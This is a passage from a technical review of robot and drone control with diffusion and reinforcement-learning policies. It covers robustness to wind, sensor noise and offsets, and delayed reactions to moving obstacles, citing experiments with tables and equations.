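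Set-points give this protection only if they stay fixed relative to the room. If the policy defines each chunk relative to the drone's latest position and commands it to stay there, the set-point moves downwind with the drone, which drifts about another 11 cm in every chunk. A policy can learn to correct this drift if its demonstrations include returns to the route.

### Diffusion policies on flying robot arms

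Gupta and colleagues tested a diffusion policy on a six-rotor aircraft with an arm. The policy's training data contained no aircraft dynamics, because people had recorded the demonstrations with a handheld gripper. The policy produced a path for the gripper, and a model predictive controller coordinated the aircraft and arm to follow it. The controller simulates the aircraft's motion a short time ahead and chooses the commands that minimise a cost.

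The same simulation supplies the tracking cost that guides the denoising. This cost is the weighted sum of the squared position and orientation errors that the controller predicts along a proposed chunk. The controller's state contains the aircraft's position, orientation and velocity and the arm's joint angles, but not the wind, so a gust can influence the guidance only after it has moved the aircraft.

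Guidance raised success by an average of more than 9% across four simulated tasks without an added disturbance, and by more than 20% with one. The disturbance was noise added to the aircraft's position to reproduce the real aircraft's average tracking error of about 3 cm while hovering. This noise tests how well the policy performs on a shaky platform, but a steady crosswind would push the aircraft in the same direction for much longer.

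In one simulated task, the robot had to put a 1 cm peg into a 2 cm hole, which was smaller than the average disturbance. Guidance helped by delaying insertion until it was feasible. Without guidance, performance collapsed under the disturbance, but very strong guidance also hurt performance by producing overcautious motions unlike those in the training data.

On the real aircraft, the guided policy inserted a peg in 5 of 5 trials, whereas the unguided policy dropped the peg or ran out of time. The guided policy also picked lemons in 4 of 5 trials, installed a light bulb in 3 of 3, and inserted a peg in a new environment in 4 of 5. The policy ran at only about 1.5 Hz, so the controller had to handle any fast disturbance between action chunks.

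Zhan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar system indoors and outdoors in *Aerial Manipulation in the Wild with Onboard Perception*. They trained a diffusion policy on 80 indoor demonstrations from a handheld gripper and ran it without retraining. The aircraft pushed a 20 mm stick into a 50 mm hole in all five indoor trials and all three trials in a grass field. Its average tracking error was about 10% of the arm's length in both places.

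Zhan and colleagues give no wind speed, and the nearly identical tracking errors suggest that the wind may have been light. Luck could also explain the result of only three trials, since a system that succeeds 37% of the time would manage three in a row about once in 20 attempts. Both groups used six-rotor aircraft that can push sideways without tilting. An ordinary quadrotor has to tilt first, which delays its response to a crosswind.

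### Predicting the disturbance with diffusion

Das, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *DroneDiffusion*, used a diffusion model for a different purpose. Their model predicts forces, and a conventional controller chooses the commands. They write the drone's motion as

$$\bar m\,\ddot p+\mathcal H=u,$$

where $p$ is position, $u$ the thrust force and $\bar m$ an assumed mass. The leftover term $\mathcal H$ covers everything else, including gravity, wind, drag and any error in the assumed mass. The diffusion model receives the drone's position, velocity, acceleration and previous command, and generates a sequence of future values of $\mathcal H$. The controller adds the predicted force to its command to cancel the real one. An adaptive term raises the controller's effort when tracking errors persist.

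The training flights followed simple paths with payloads of 0.2 and 0.6 kg. With a 0.8 kg payload and a higher speed than in training, the average tracking error was 8.9 cm, compared with 10.2 to 11.2 cm for four other methods. When the drone hovered in wind from two fans, the error was 16.2 cm, compared with 17.7 to 19.8 cm for the others. This was only 1.5 cm better than the next best method, and Das and colleagues do not report the spread across their ten trials.

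In a test more relevant to action chunks, Das and colleagues saved computation by reusing one generated sequence for several control steps while the drone hovered for a minute. The drone never crashed with short reuse, but it crashed in 20% of trials when they used 32 predictions from each sequence and in 60% when they used 64. At their control rate of 30 Hz, that meant roughly one and two seconds between new predictions. They attribute the crashes to outdated measurements. A diffusion policy that sends forces rather than set-points could have the same problem in changing wind.

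### The same policy design with two low-level controllers

Evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from rewards, shows how much the low-level controller matters. In *GustPilot*, Habel, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained policies to fly a 50 g quadrotor through gates. The policies received the drone's motion and the gate's position, but no wind measurement, and they sent velocity set-points. The simulation had one gate and one fan.

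Habel and colleagues compared the drone's default controller with incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion, which works from measured acceleration. Its main step is

$$T_{\text{new}}=T_{\text{old}}+(a_{\text{desired}}-a_{\text{measured}}),$$

where $T$ is the thrust vector divided by the drone's mass. If wind pushes the drone to the right at 1 m/s², that push appears in the measured acceleration, and the controller adds 1 m/s² of thrust to the left. It needs no model of the wind and does not have to wait for a large position error.

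The two controllers' policies had the same design, rewards and training procedure. Each controller made ten real flights in each of four scenarios, with fan-generated wind of up to 3.5 m/s.

| Conditions | Completed flights, acceleration-based controller | Completed flights, default controller |
|---|---|---|
| No wind | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Four fixed fans | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| One fan following the drone | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
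| One fan following the drone, one moving gate | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

This difference was hard to predict from the drone's behaviour in still air. Some of it may come from tuning, since the comparison used the default controller as supplied. Tuning had a large effect in Huang's simulations. A conventional controller with gains intended for a 27 g drone crashed the 0.83 kg racer in every windy test. Another, tuned for the racer in calm air, never crashed it and held its position more accurately in wind than any of the learned policies.

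### How realistic the training wind has to be

Huang's main experiment tested whether policies need realistic wind during training. Each policy learned to hover by reinforcement learning, commanding the four rotor speeds directly 30 times a second. It trained in one of five conditions: no wind, simple gusts, random turbulence, turbulence with added vortices and gust fronts, or wind from a detailed fluid simulation. Huang then tested every policy in all five conditions in simulation, with mean wind speeds from 0 to 12 m/s.

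On the racing quadrotor, the type of wind used in training made little difference. In the main comparison, where the windy tests used 8 m/s wind, average position errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.33 m and crash rates from 0% to 14%. Policies trained without wind crashed in 6% to 10% of trials, while those trained with simple gusts crashed in at most 2%.

Huang ranks gust training first in every test, but the crash counts do not support a firm ranking. In the three most complex winds, the gust-trained policies crashed in 2% of trials and the vortex-trained policies in none, a difference of one crash in 50. On the 27 g quadrotor, crash rates in 8 m/s turbulence ranged from 36% to 58%, and policies trained without wind crashed least. It is safer to conclude that simple gusts were good enough for the racer and that no kind of training wind made the 27 g quadrotor reliable.

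Huang recommends that engineers work on actuator and sensor models rather than on making turbulence more realistic. These models describe how motors respond, how thrust changes in oblique airflow and how long measurements are delayed. The experiment supports the advice about turbulence better than the advice about actuators, because it varied the wind and kept the drone's model fixed.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a hovering policy in *AirGym*, a platform for training drones by reinforcement learning. The policy commands thrust and rotation rates. Changing the simulated drone's inertia, motor lag, torque and feedback delay left almost no lasting error in height. But when they changed the throttle needed for hovering by 20%, the drone settled 64 cm too low or 43 cm too high. A wrong hover throttle acts like a constant vertical force, and this policy could not remove the resulting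 offset.

They also flew real drones around a figure-of-eight in an outdoor breeze, using policies trained with and without domain randomisation. The randomisation included random forces and timing errors.

| Flight speed | Success without randomisation | Success with randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s | 30% | 60% |
| 2.5 m/s | 20% | 50% |

Randomisation helped, but the drones still failed in about half of the flights. The team does not report the wind speed. The outdoor flights relied on position estimates from a camera and motion sensors, so randomisation may have helped partly by making the drones more tolerant of errors in those estimates.

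The best type of command varied between AirGym's tasks. Policies that commanded thrust and rotation rates had the lowest hovering error, while policies that commanded velocity hit more targets. These policies take a new observation at every step, which makes commanding thrust less dangerous. A diffusion policy that executes a long chunk of actions lacks this advantage.

### Estimating the wind and choosing a different route

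Tang and colleagues built WAND, a reinforcement learning system, to resist the wind and to choose routes with more room on the downwind side. A small network estimates the disturbance acceleration from the last third of a second of thrust commands, orientation, acceleration and velocity (ten samples at 30 Hz). In simulation, its typical error was 0.08 m/s² in constant wind, 0.12 in gusts, 0.19 in turbulence and 0.20 in a mixture of all three.

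WAND subtracts the estimated disturbance from the acceleration command, so the drone pushes against the wind. Without compensation, a disturbance of 1 m/s² causes an offset of 17 cm for the quadrotor in the running example. With compensation, an estimation error of 0.2 m/s² would leave an offset of about 3 cm.

The navigation policy also receives the estimate. During training, it loses reward if it has less than

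$$0.5+0.3\,\lVert\hat a_w\rVert\text{ metres}$$

of free space in the direction the wind is pushing, where $\hat a_w$ is the estimated disturbance in m/s². A disturbance of 1 m/s² therefore calls for 0.8 m. Giving the policy the estimate without this reward brought no marked improvement over compensation alone.

In 12 simulated wind settings, with 50 trials each, the full WAND method raised the success rate by an average of 8.3 percentage points over compensation alone. The clearest test used one obstacle course with a 7.5 m/s crosswind from one side or the other. WAND passed the central obstacles on different sides depending on the wind, and succeeded in all 20 trials in each direction. Compensation alone succeeded in 12 of 20 trials in one direction and none in the other. Tasim and Sun (2026) also gave a reinforcement learning controller a learned wind estimate.

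In real flights with fan wind of up to about 7.2 m/s, WAND succeeded in 18 of 20 trials and compensation alone in 13, but this difference could be due to chance. The navigation policy transferred without further training, but Tang and colleagues first adjusted the wind estimator using about ten minutes of real flight data. Their training wind was the same everywhere in the room, so it did not include the sheltered areas and eddies that form behind obstacles.

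### Retraining the policy during flight

*Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025) retrains the policy during flight instead of giving it an estimate of the wind as an input. The hovering policy receives only the drone's current position, orientation and velocity, so it cannot infer wind from past observations. Every three seconds, a separate set of networks learns the difference between the accelerations the simulator predicts and those from the last few seconds of flight. Every five seconds, the system adds this difference to the simulator and retrains the policy there.

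The simulator is differentiable, meaning the computer can calculate gradients, which show how a small change in the policy's weights would affect the simulated flight. This makes each update fast, taking about 1.5 seconds on a powerful workstation. Unlike in behaviour cloning, the policy learns from these gradients rather than from an expert's actions.

In a detailed flight simulator, Pan, Xing and colleagues applied the same constant acceleration along all three axes and measured the final hovering error. They compared their method with DATT, a reinforcement learning controller that estimates disturbances but keeps its weights fixed.

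| Disturbance on each axis | Without adaptation | Retraining in flight | DATT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 cm | 1.5 cm | 1.3 cm |
| 0.5 m/s² | 32.8 cm | 0.8 cm | 0.9 cm |
| 2 m/s² | 122.8 cm | 10.5 cm | 23.1 cm |

DATT's training covered disturbances of up to 1 m/s² per axis. Within that range it was as accurate as a retrained policy, but beyond it the error grew sharply. DATT crashed when the drone had to follow a path in the largest disturbance. A policy with an estimator therefore still needs training data that cover the disturbances the estimator may output.

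Retraining corrected most of the error after two or three updates, both in simulation and on a real drone in fan wind. That is fast enough to help with a payload or a steady wind lasting minutes, but much too slow for a gust that lasts a second.

### What should carry over to diffusion policies

A low-level controller that compensates for wind should also help a diffusion policy, because it acts on the set-points regardless of how the policy generated them. The flying-arm results partly support this. But the 3.5 m/s fan tests by Habel and colleagues do not establish how well this would work on a quadrotor running a diffusion policy, because their policies could adjust velocity commands to the drone's latest motion, while a diffusion policy executes a whole chunk of commands before adjusting.

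Training in varied wind is riskier to carry over. Suppose wind accelerates the drone at 1 m/s², from the left in half of the expert's demonstrations and from the right in the other half, and the expert tilts to cancel it. If the policy's observations do not reveal the wind's direction, a diffusion policy that has learned both responses will tilt the wrong way half of the time. The wind and the tilt then push the same way, and the drone moves 0.64 m during the 0.8-second chunk. A regression policy would average the two responses and keep the drone level, so it would move 0.32 m. Training in varied wind therefore requires either observations that identify the wind or set-points that leave the tilt to a low-level controller.

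A diffusion policy could take a wind estimate like WAND's as one of its observations. The demonstrations would then have to come from an expert who knows the wind and chooses routes accordingly, because behaviour cloning has no reward for keeping clear on the downwind side. Guidance might add that preference at run time by penalising action chunks that leave too little space downwind. The flying-arm studies did not test this.

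Retraining during flight would be the hardest method to transfer to diffusion policies. Pan, Xing and colleagues updated a network with two hidden layers, whereas a diffusion policy is usually far larger and needs several passes to produce one chunk of actions. They got similar results by training only a small add-on to the network's weights, which could reduce the computation needed. But their method needs a reward and a differentiable simulator, and ordinary behaviour cloning provides neither.

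## Noisy and biased sensors

Sensor errors are observation shifts because they change what the policy observes but not the drone's physics. In the running example, the simulator supplied exact positions, but the real drone has to estimate its position from cameras and motion sensors, and the estimate may be 20 cm off.

Denoising in a diffusion policy cleans only the action chunk, not the sensor readings, so a wrong reading leads to a clean chunk for the wrong situation. The noise that denoising starts from can also cause errors, even with perfect sensors. *$\widetilde{\varepsilon}$* (2026) reports this for vision-language-action models, which choose actions from camera images and a written instruction. The same starting noise pushed their actions in a similar direction across different tasks.

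### Random noise, drift and constant offsets

Let $W_h$ be the true position at observation $h$. The sensor reading is

$$Y_h=W_h+\delta+d_h+\varepsilon_h .$$

The random noise $\varepsilon_h$ is independent across observations. The drift $d_h$ changes slowly, as when a robot estimates its position by adding up its own movements. The offset $\delta$ stays constant, as with a camera mounted slightly askew. Averaging $n$ readings divides the typical random error by $\sqrt n$, but removes little of the drift over a short period and none of the offset.

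Suppose the quadrotor should fly along a line, and each chunk corrects 20% of the sideways distance $x$ that the latest reading shows. If the reading has an error $e_h$, the distance follows

$$x_{h+1}=0.8\,x_h-0.2\,e_h .$$

| Error in the position reading | Typical distance from the line |
|---|---|
| Random noise, standard deviation 20 cm | 6.7 cm |
| Drift, standard deviation 20 cm, correlation 0.9 between observations | 16.5 cm |
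| Constant offset of 20 cm | 20 cm |

With a constant offset of 20 cm, the drone comes to rest 20 cm from the line, where the sensor reads zero. The strength of the corrections affects how fast it gets there but not where it stops. Gentle corrections do filter random noise, while a policy that corrected the whole distance at once would pass all 20 cm of noise on to the drone's motion.

The damage also depends on whether the low-level controller uses the faulty reading. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated robot arms and vision-language-action models that generate actions by flow matching, regression or other methods. Average success was 93.1% with random errors of about 1 cm and 2° in the hand pose reported to the policy, and 93.2% without them. Most of the models seem to locate the arm in the camera images, and two of the eight in this average ignore the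 reported pose.

In a test of one regression policy, success was 96% when only the policy received 2 cm of noise, but fell to 47% when the noise also entered the controller's own estimate. A drone's policy and controller often share one position estimate, so errors in that estimate can affect both.

X-VLA, a flow-matching policy that commands absolute hand positions, shows that the type of action matters too. It was the only model whose success rate dropped sharply with random errors in the reported pose, from 97.6% to 77.7% at 5 cm and 8°. But it was barely affected by a constant misalignment between camera and arm, which rotated every commanded movement. Across all eight models, a 10° misalignment reduced average success to 75.2%. Cui and colleagues suggest that an absolute target lets the arm keep correcting the remaining distance, while errors in commanded displacements can add up.

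Small constant errors are sometimes harmless. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), calibration errors of about 20 mm and 2°, fixed for each trial, lowered a vision-language-action model's success only from 52.56% to 52.13%. *Spatially Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports no noticeable loss from slight calibration shifts on a real arm, though without a controlled test. Even large drift can be tolerable when a task needs little precision. In *ERA* (2026), an object-finding system that is not a diffusion policy kept 95% of its usual success rate when its position estimate drifted by an average of 0.96 metres by the end of a trial.

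### How a policy learns to discount a noisy reading

Engineers often add noise to the observations during training so that the policy relies less on any single reading. Adding noise to the expert's actions instead produces examples of recovery. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, measured how much policies discount a noisy reading and whether discounting it protects them once they control the robot.

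The experiments used two simulated tasks from the Robomimic benchmark, with 200 human demonstrations each. In Square, a robot arm fits a nut onto a peg, and in Can, it picks up a can and places it elsewhere. The policies received only the object's position and orientation and the robot's state, without images. The two learners were a diffusion policy, which predicted 16 actions and executed 8, and a regression policy, which predicted chunks of the same length.

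Malili added independent Gaussian noise to the object's position in every training observation, with a standard deviation of about 6, 12 or 24 mm. Diffusion policies for the Can task were also trained with noise of 9 and 18 mm. Each configuration used two random seeds.

To measure the discount, Malili moved the object reading by 5 mm in each direction before the grasp and recorded how much the policy's actions changed. The ratio $\alpha$ divides this change by the corresponding change for a policy trained on exact readings. A value of 1 means that both policies rely on the reading equally, and 0 means that the tested policy ignores it.

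The position of the robot's hand also gives the policy a clue to where the object is, because human demonstrators steer the hand towards the object in the training data. Malili calls this clue a proprioceptive anchor (proprioception is a robot's sensing of its own body).

Consider one coordinate $W$ of the object's position. Let $m$ be the value that the robot's state suggests, with error variance $V$, and let $Y$ be the sensor reading, with error variance $s^2$. A weighted estimate

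$$\hat W=(1-\alpha)m+\alpha Y$$

has error variance $(1-\alpha)^2V+\alpha^2s^2$ if the two errors are independent. This is smallest where its derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is zero:

$$-2(1-\alpha)V+2\alpha s^2=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha=\frac{V}{V+s^2}.$$

If the expert's action changes by $G$ for each millimetre the object moves, the policy's action changes by $G\alpha$ for each millimetre the reading changes. Squared-error training pushes a regression policy towards this response, and the average action of a well-trained diffusion policy responds the same way.

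For diffusion policies on Square, $\sqrt V$ was about 6.5 mm. With 12 mm of noise,

$$\alpha=\frac{6.5^2}{6.5^2+12^2}=\frac{42.25}{186.25}\approx0.23 .$$

A 10 mm error in the reading therefore moves the policy's estimate of the nut's position by only 2.3 mm.

### The classical formula and ten new predictions

Statisticians have long used the same formula for regression with noisy inputs, but they take $V$ from the data. On Square, a linear model that predicts the nut's position from the robot's state is typically wrong by about 30 mm. That gives $\alpha=0.86$, far above the measured 0.23.

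Malili wrote down the classical predictions before training the noisy policies. The predictions ranked seven noise conditions in roughly the right order, but their values for $\alpha$ were off by 0.245 on average, more than the preset limit of 0.15.

The new law instead uses a value of $V$ measured from a trained policy. Malili measured $V$ once for each learner and task, at 12 mm of noise, and used it to predict $\alpha$ at other noise levels before training any policies at those levels.

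| Task and policy | Noise | Measured $\alpha$ | New law | Classical formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, regression | 6 mm | 0.841 | 0.849 | 0.959 |
| Square, regression | 24 mm | 0.315 | 0.295 | 0.597 |
| Square, diffusion | 6 mm | 0.431 | 0.525 | 0.960 |
| Square, diffusion | 24 mm | 0.093 | 0.071 | 0.598 |
| Can, regression | 6 mm | 0.814 | 0.849 | 0.941 |
| Can, regression | 24 mm | 0.389 | 0.349 | 0.551 |
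| Can, diffusion | 6 mm | 0.527 | 0.542 | 0.946 |
| Can, diffusion | 9 mm | 0.354 | 0.359 | 0.888 |
| Can, diffusion | 18 mm | 0.137 | 0.133 | 0.683 |
| Can, diffusion | 24 mm | 0.087 | 0.082 | 0.564 |

The law's average error was 0.025, and all ten predictions were within the preset tolerances, though the one for diffusion on Square at 6 mm was only just within. The classical formula's average error was 0.37, and its predictions were all outside the tolerances.

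With exact readings, the policy misjudged the object's position by between 0.3% and 5.2% of the object's distance from its average position. This rules out another possible explanation for the values of $\alpha$, that the policy overestimates the noise and pulls every reading towards the average. If it did, the error would have been 37% to 75%.

The law does not explain why the policies rely so heavily on the robot's state. Diffusion policies behaved as if the robot's state located the object to within about 7 mm, and regression policies as if it did so to within about 15 mm. Overfitting probably contributes. When Malili trained the regression policy on 50 demonstrations instead of 200, $\alpha$ at 12 mm of noise fell from 0.60 to 0.36, so the policy relied more on the robot's state with less data. Engineers therefore cannot calculate $\alpha$ from a dataset alone and need at least one trained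 policy to measure $V$.

The law also fails to capture the effect of slowly varying noise. Malili trained diffusion policies on Square with 12 mm errors that persisted for about 0.2 seconds. With a single observation, $\alpha$ averaged over all three axes was 0.27, compared with 0.19 for independent noise, although a fixed $V$ predicts no difference. Giving the policy four successive observations raised $\alpha$ to 0.41 for the persistent errors and 0.49 for independent noise. The larger gain for independent noise is expected, because averaging removes more of it.

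### Why the protection fails when the policy is in control

During training, the robot's state results from the choices of a demonstrator who could see the object, but in operation it results from the policy's own earlier actions. If those actions aimed at the wrong place, the robot's state also points there.

If every reading places a can 10 mm too far to the right, then until the gripper touches something, the policy receives the same readings and robot states as it would if the can really were 10 mm further right. A policy that can reach a can in that position must therefore also reach there when the readings are false, whatever its value of $\alpha$.

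As a simplification, suppose the robot's state always points to the policy's previous estimate. With $\alpha=0.23$, each new chunk moves the estimate 23% of the remaining distance towards the false position. The estimate has covered 73% of the original distance after five chunks and 93% after ten.

To test this, Malili applied constant offsets of 10 mm and recorded where the robot first closed its gripper. The shift in this position, relative to the shift for a policy trained on exact readings, exceeded $\alpha$ in all 24 noise-trained policies. Of these, 15 were competent enough and had a low enough $\alpha$ for a clear test. Eight followed the offset fully by the preset criterion, and seven partly. None was as well protected against the offset as $\alpha$ suggested, although the uncertainty range for one diffusion policy reached down to its $\alpha$.

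Malili had predicted that all the policies would follow the offset fully, but seven followed it only partly, so the results were mixed for both learners. Three of the seven were regression policies. These also covered only 60% to 81% of the distance when the can or nut had really moved, so their partial response to the offset came from sluggishness rather than protection against it. Malili did not run this check on the other four, which were diffusion policies and may have had some real protection.

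Malili also expected noisy training to protect against larger offsets, but it raised success by between 0 and 20 percentage points, too little to count as protection in such small samples. Another prediction was that the anchor would help average out fast noise, but policies trained on exact readings already averaged over several observations, probably because they executed actions in chunks.

All these results come from simulation with artificial Gaussian noise and two seeds per configuration. Real camera errors depend on the viewpoint and on which objects block the view. The policies received object positions directly, so the law has not been tested for policies that act on images.

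### Constant offsets on a robot hand and a drone

Reinforcement learning policies also cope better with random noise than with constant offsets. In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent policy, which has a memory of earlier observations, to join two parts held in one robot hand. The policy receives the hand's joint angles and an estimated position and direction for each part. In training, the position estimates had random errors of 1 cm on each axis, redrawn at every step.

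In the marker task, fitting a cap onto a pen, the policy earned an average reward of 1,280 under training conditions, 964 with 3 cm of random noise, and 671 with a constant 3 cm offset added to the usual noise. A policy that received only the joint angles earned 338, so even offset object readings were better than none. In the syringe task, however, large offsets reduced the reward below that of the policy without object readings.

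Training may explain part of the difference, because it included random position errors but no constant ones. Neither test fully represents a finger blocking the camera's view. Pei and colleagues found that most usable estimates for a partly covered object were within 1.5 cm of the uncovered estimate, but severe blocking could cause large errors or make the system lose the object.

The contrast was much larger for a drone. Joshi, Kapur and Kandath (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning based Obstacle Avoidance for UAVs under Measurement Uncertainty*, trained three reinforcement learning policies to fly past obstacles to a target, one with exact positions and the others with random position errors of 0.1 and 1 metre. Each policy received the distances to the target and the nearest obstacle, calculated from the drone's estimated position, and commanded the drone's velocity. The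 team tested each setting in 1,000 simulated flights.

| Noise in training | Success with exact readings | Success with random noise | Success with a constant offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 60% | Near 0% at 2 m | Near 0% at 0.16 m |
| 0.1 m | About 72% | 56% at 3 m | Steady up to 0.11 m, then a sharp fall |
| 1 m | Near 0% | About 50% at 0.3 m, then a slow decline | Near 0% throughout |

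An offset of 0.16 metres harmed the policy trained on exact positions about as much as random noise of 2 metres. Two standard filters reduced the effect of random noise on this policy but not the effect of the offset, because they smooth the readings towards their average, and an offset makes that average wrong.

Adding random noise to offset readings sometimes helped. Joshi and colleagues tested two policies, one trained without noise and one trained with 0.1 metres of noise, on a real 27 g quadrotor whose readings were offset by 0.15 metres. Each policy failed in all five flights. When they added random noise of 0.8 metres to the readings, each policy succeeded in all five. With 1.3 metres of added noise, only one of the ten flights succeeded.

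This is probably because a flight counted as a success as soon as the drone came within 10 cm of the target. An offset can make the drone settle just outside that distance, and random noise can then move it inside. A drone that had to stay on course in a narrow gap would be unlikely to benefit from the noise.

### What noisy training buys and what it costs

The drone policy trained with 0.1 metres of noise did better than the one trained on exact positions, even when the test readings were exact. Ten times as much training noise ruined performance with exact readings. A moderate amount of noise can therefore help a reinforcement learning policy, but the benefit did not carry over to Malili's diffusion policies. These are their success rates with exact readings:

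| Noise in training | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 82% |
| 6 mm | 88% | 70% |
| 12 mm | 65% | 43% |
| 24 mm | 22% | 43% |

When Malili tested the policies with 12 mm of random noise, none of the noise-trained diffusion configurations did better on average than the policies trained on exact readings, so improved robustness did not make up for the loss. On the Can task they did worse by 12 to 72 percentage points. The regression policies, by contrast, gained 17 to 30 points on the Square task, and their success with exact readings depended only weakly on $\alpha$.

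Malili then used $\alpha$ to predict the success of new diffusion policies on Can, trained at 9 and 18 mm. The success rates predicted from their measured $\alpha$ were 76.0% and 40.2%, and the actual rates were 75.8% and 37.5%. So $\alpha$ can be used to predict poor performance before a policy runs. However, $\alpha$ may not cause the poor performance, because the amount of training noise predicted success equally well.

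Image-based diffusion policies can tolerate some random noise without special training. In *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, Chen, Xue and Chen (2024) added random noise to the camera images of policies trained by Chi and colleagues. In 50 simulated trials per setting, success fell from 92% to 88% on the Can task and from 92% to 82% on the Square task. Noise designed to mislead a policy can do far more harm.

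Training with errors that resemble the real ones is a more promising way to handle drift. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that learned a dance in simulation, with random noise in its position readings. On the real robot, the position estimate drifted, and the robot followed it sideways and sometimes fell. Retraining with simulated drift taught the policy to rely less on absolute position. Its reward in simulation fell from 40.3 to 35.4, but the real robot danced unsupported on a hard floor for 22 seconds. The earlier version had needed a foam mat and someone to steady it.

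Learning to ignore a bad reading helps only if the task does not need that reading or another sensor supplies the same information. For example, a dancing robot can keep its balance without its exact position in the room, but a robot arm needs the position of the can it is reaching for.

Another approach is to correct the estimate before it reaches the policy. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) trains a network to do this with a loss based on the error accumulated over a limited window of steps. Random errors tend to cancel within the window, while consistent drift grows. Windows of up to about 20 steps contain too little drift to learn from, and in windows of about 100 steps or more, accumulated noise obscures the drift. With the usual loss, which treats each step separately, further training eventually reduced the error at individual steps but increased the error over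 the path, because the network was fitting random noise.

A racing drone in *Onboard UAV State Estimation for Fast Flights Without External Localization Systems* (2026) estimates the drift directly. It compares the position from its camera and motion sensors with the position implied by visible landmarks, then uses a Kalman filter to track the difference and how fast it is changing. The filter can correct for drift here because the landmarks provide an independent reference. When no landmarks are visible, the last drift estimate is reliable for only a short time.

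## Moving obstacles and late reactions

Even with exact sensors, the quadrotor in the running example can hit a person who walks across the hall. One possible cause is that its training flights contained only static obstacles, so the policy never learned to allow for motion. Another is delay, because the policy may choose a path that was safe at its last observation but no longer is. The first problem requires new training data or an added rule about obstacles, and the second requires faster updates.

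### How far a person walks between observations

The quadrotor's policy takes about 0.1 seconds to compute a chunk, and the drone then executes eight set-points over 0.8 seconds. By the end of the last set-point, the observation it was based on is 0.9 seconds old. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 1.35 metres in that time.

This is the worst case. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Catch Me If You Can*, estimate the average delay before a change in the scene can affect the robot's actions as

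$$T_{\text{react}}=T_{\text{update}}+\frac{R}{2}\,\Delta ,$$

where $T_{\text{update}}$ is the computing time, $R$ is the number of actions executed between updates and $\Delta$ is the duration of one action. The change can come at any moment between two updates, so on average it waits half an interval. For the quadrotor this gives 0.5 seconds, or 0.75 metres of walking.

### Why one frame cannot reveal velocity

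A single position reading is the same whether the person is standing still, walking left or walking right. Two readings $p_1$ and $p_2$, taken $s$ seconds apart, give a velocity and therefore a forecast for $T$ seconds ahead:

$$\hat p=p_2+\frac{T}{s}(p_2-p_1).$$

The forecast amplifies sensor noise. If each reading has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the forecast's typical error is

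$$\sigma\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{T}{s}\right)^2+\left(\frac{T}{s}\right)^2}.$$

With 5 cm of noise in the position readings, a forecast 0.9 seconds ahead has an error of 67 cm if the readings are 0.1 seconds apart and 12 cm if they are 0.8 seconds apart. The wider spacing works better for someone who walks steadily, but it is slower to reveal a turn.

A second frame helps only if the policy has learned to use it. If the training flights include only static obstacles, all apparent obstacle motion comes from the drone's own movement, so the training loss does not determine how the policy responds to a walking person.

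Demonstrations with walking people are also of limited use to a policy that receives only one frame. Even if the expert always passes behind people, one frame does not show which way they are walking, so a diffusion policy will choose the wrong side about half the time, as it does when the wind direction is unknown.

### Short and long gaps with the same policy

An experiment can separate the effects of delay and missing experience only if it varies one and holds the other fixed. Wu, Li and colleagues did this in *React When You Need To* (2026) with π0.5, a vision-language-action model that generates chunks of 50 actions by flow matching. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations in which the scene did not change. A robot arm then had to pick up a cube, carry it past a person's hand and put it on a plate. In the tests with a moving obstacle, the person put a hand in the arm's path and moved it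 again whenever the arm found a way round.

The arm used asynchronous inference, with the model computing the next chunk while the robot executed the current one. Each computation took about 0.17 seconds. Wu and colleagues varied the gap between the end of one computation and the start of the next.

| Gap between computations | Cube picked up, static scene | Moving hand avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
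| 0.17 s | 6 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| 0.83 s | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 1.5 s | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Varied by events | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Delay clearly caused the collisions here. The policy avoided a moving hand when it received new images often enough, even though its fine-tuning data included no moving hands, though its pretraining may have included moving scenes. It was enough to treat the hand as static at its latest position. That may not be enough for a person who walks steadily across a drone's path, because the operator in these tests waited for the arm to change course before moving again.

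When the policy replaced its chunk every fraction of a second, the gripper often pushed the cube away before closing. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the repeated merging of chunks, which disturbs fine movements.

Their event-triggered method replans at long intervals until something relevant changes. Up to 15 times a second, a small network compares the current image with the one the policy used to compute its latest chunk, and estimates how far a human demonstrator would by now have departed from the planned actions. If two consecutive estimates exceed the 90th percentile for static scenes, the policy immediately computes a new chunk. Wu and colleagues trained this network on demonstrations that included moving obstacles, so the complete system needed such data, though the policy did not.

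The new chunk arrives while part of the old one remains. For $N$ overlapping actions, the method takes a weighted average in which the old chunk's weight on action $k$ is

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-\beta k/(N-1)}-e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},\qquad k=0,\dots,N-1 .$$

The old plan's weight falls gradually from 1 to 0, which avoids a sudden jump but slows the reaction. With $\beta=1.2$, as in the experiments, and 30 overlapping actions at 30 Hz, the old plan keeps more than half the weight for about a third of a second. Blending can also bring back mode averaging when the old and new chunks pass a person on opposite sides.

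In a second task, the arm had to put an object on a plate that the operator kept moving. The event-triggered method succeeded in 17 of 20 trials, compared with 12 for a fixed gap of 0.17 seconds, 6 for no gap and 3 for a gap of 1.5 seconds.

### Correcting each action just before it runs

Ji and colleagues shorten the delay without computing whole chunks more often. Their main tests use GR00T, another vision-language-action model, whose action generator they train by flow matching. The model stops before its last denoising step and stores the nearly finished chunk. Just before the robot executes each action, a small network takes the latest image and performs the missing step:

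$$a_h=\tilde a_h+\kappa\,\hat v(\tilde a_h,o_h).$$

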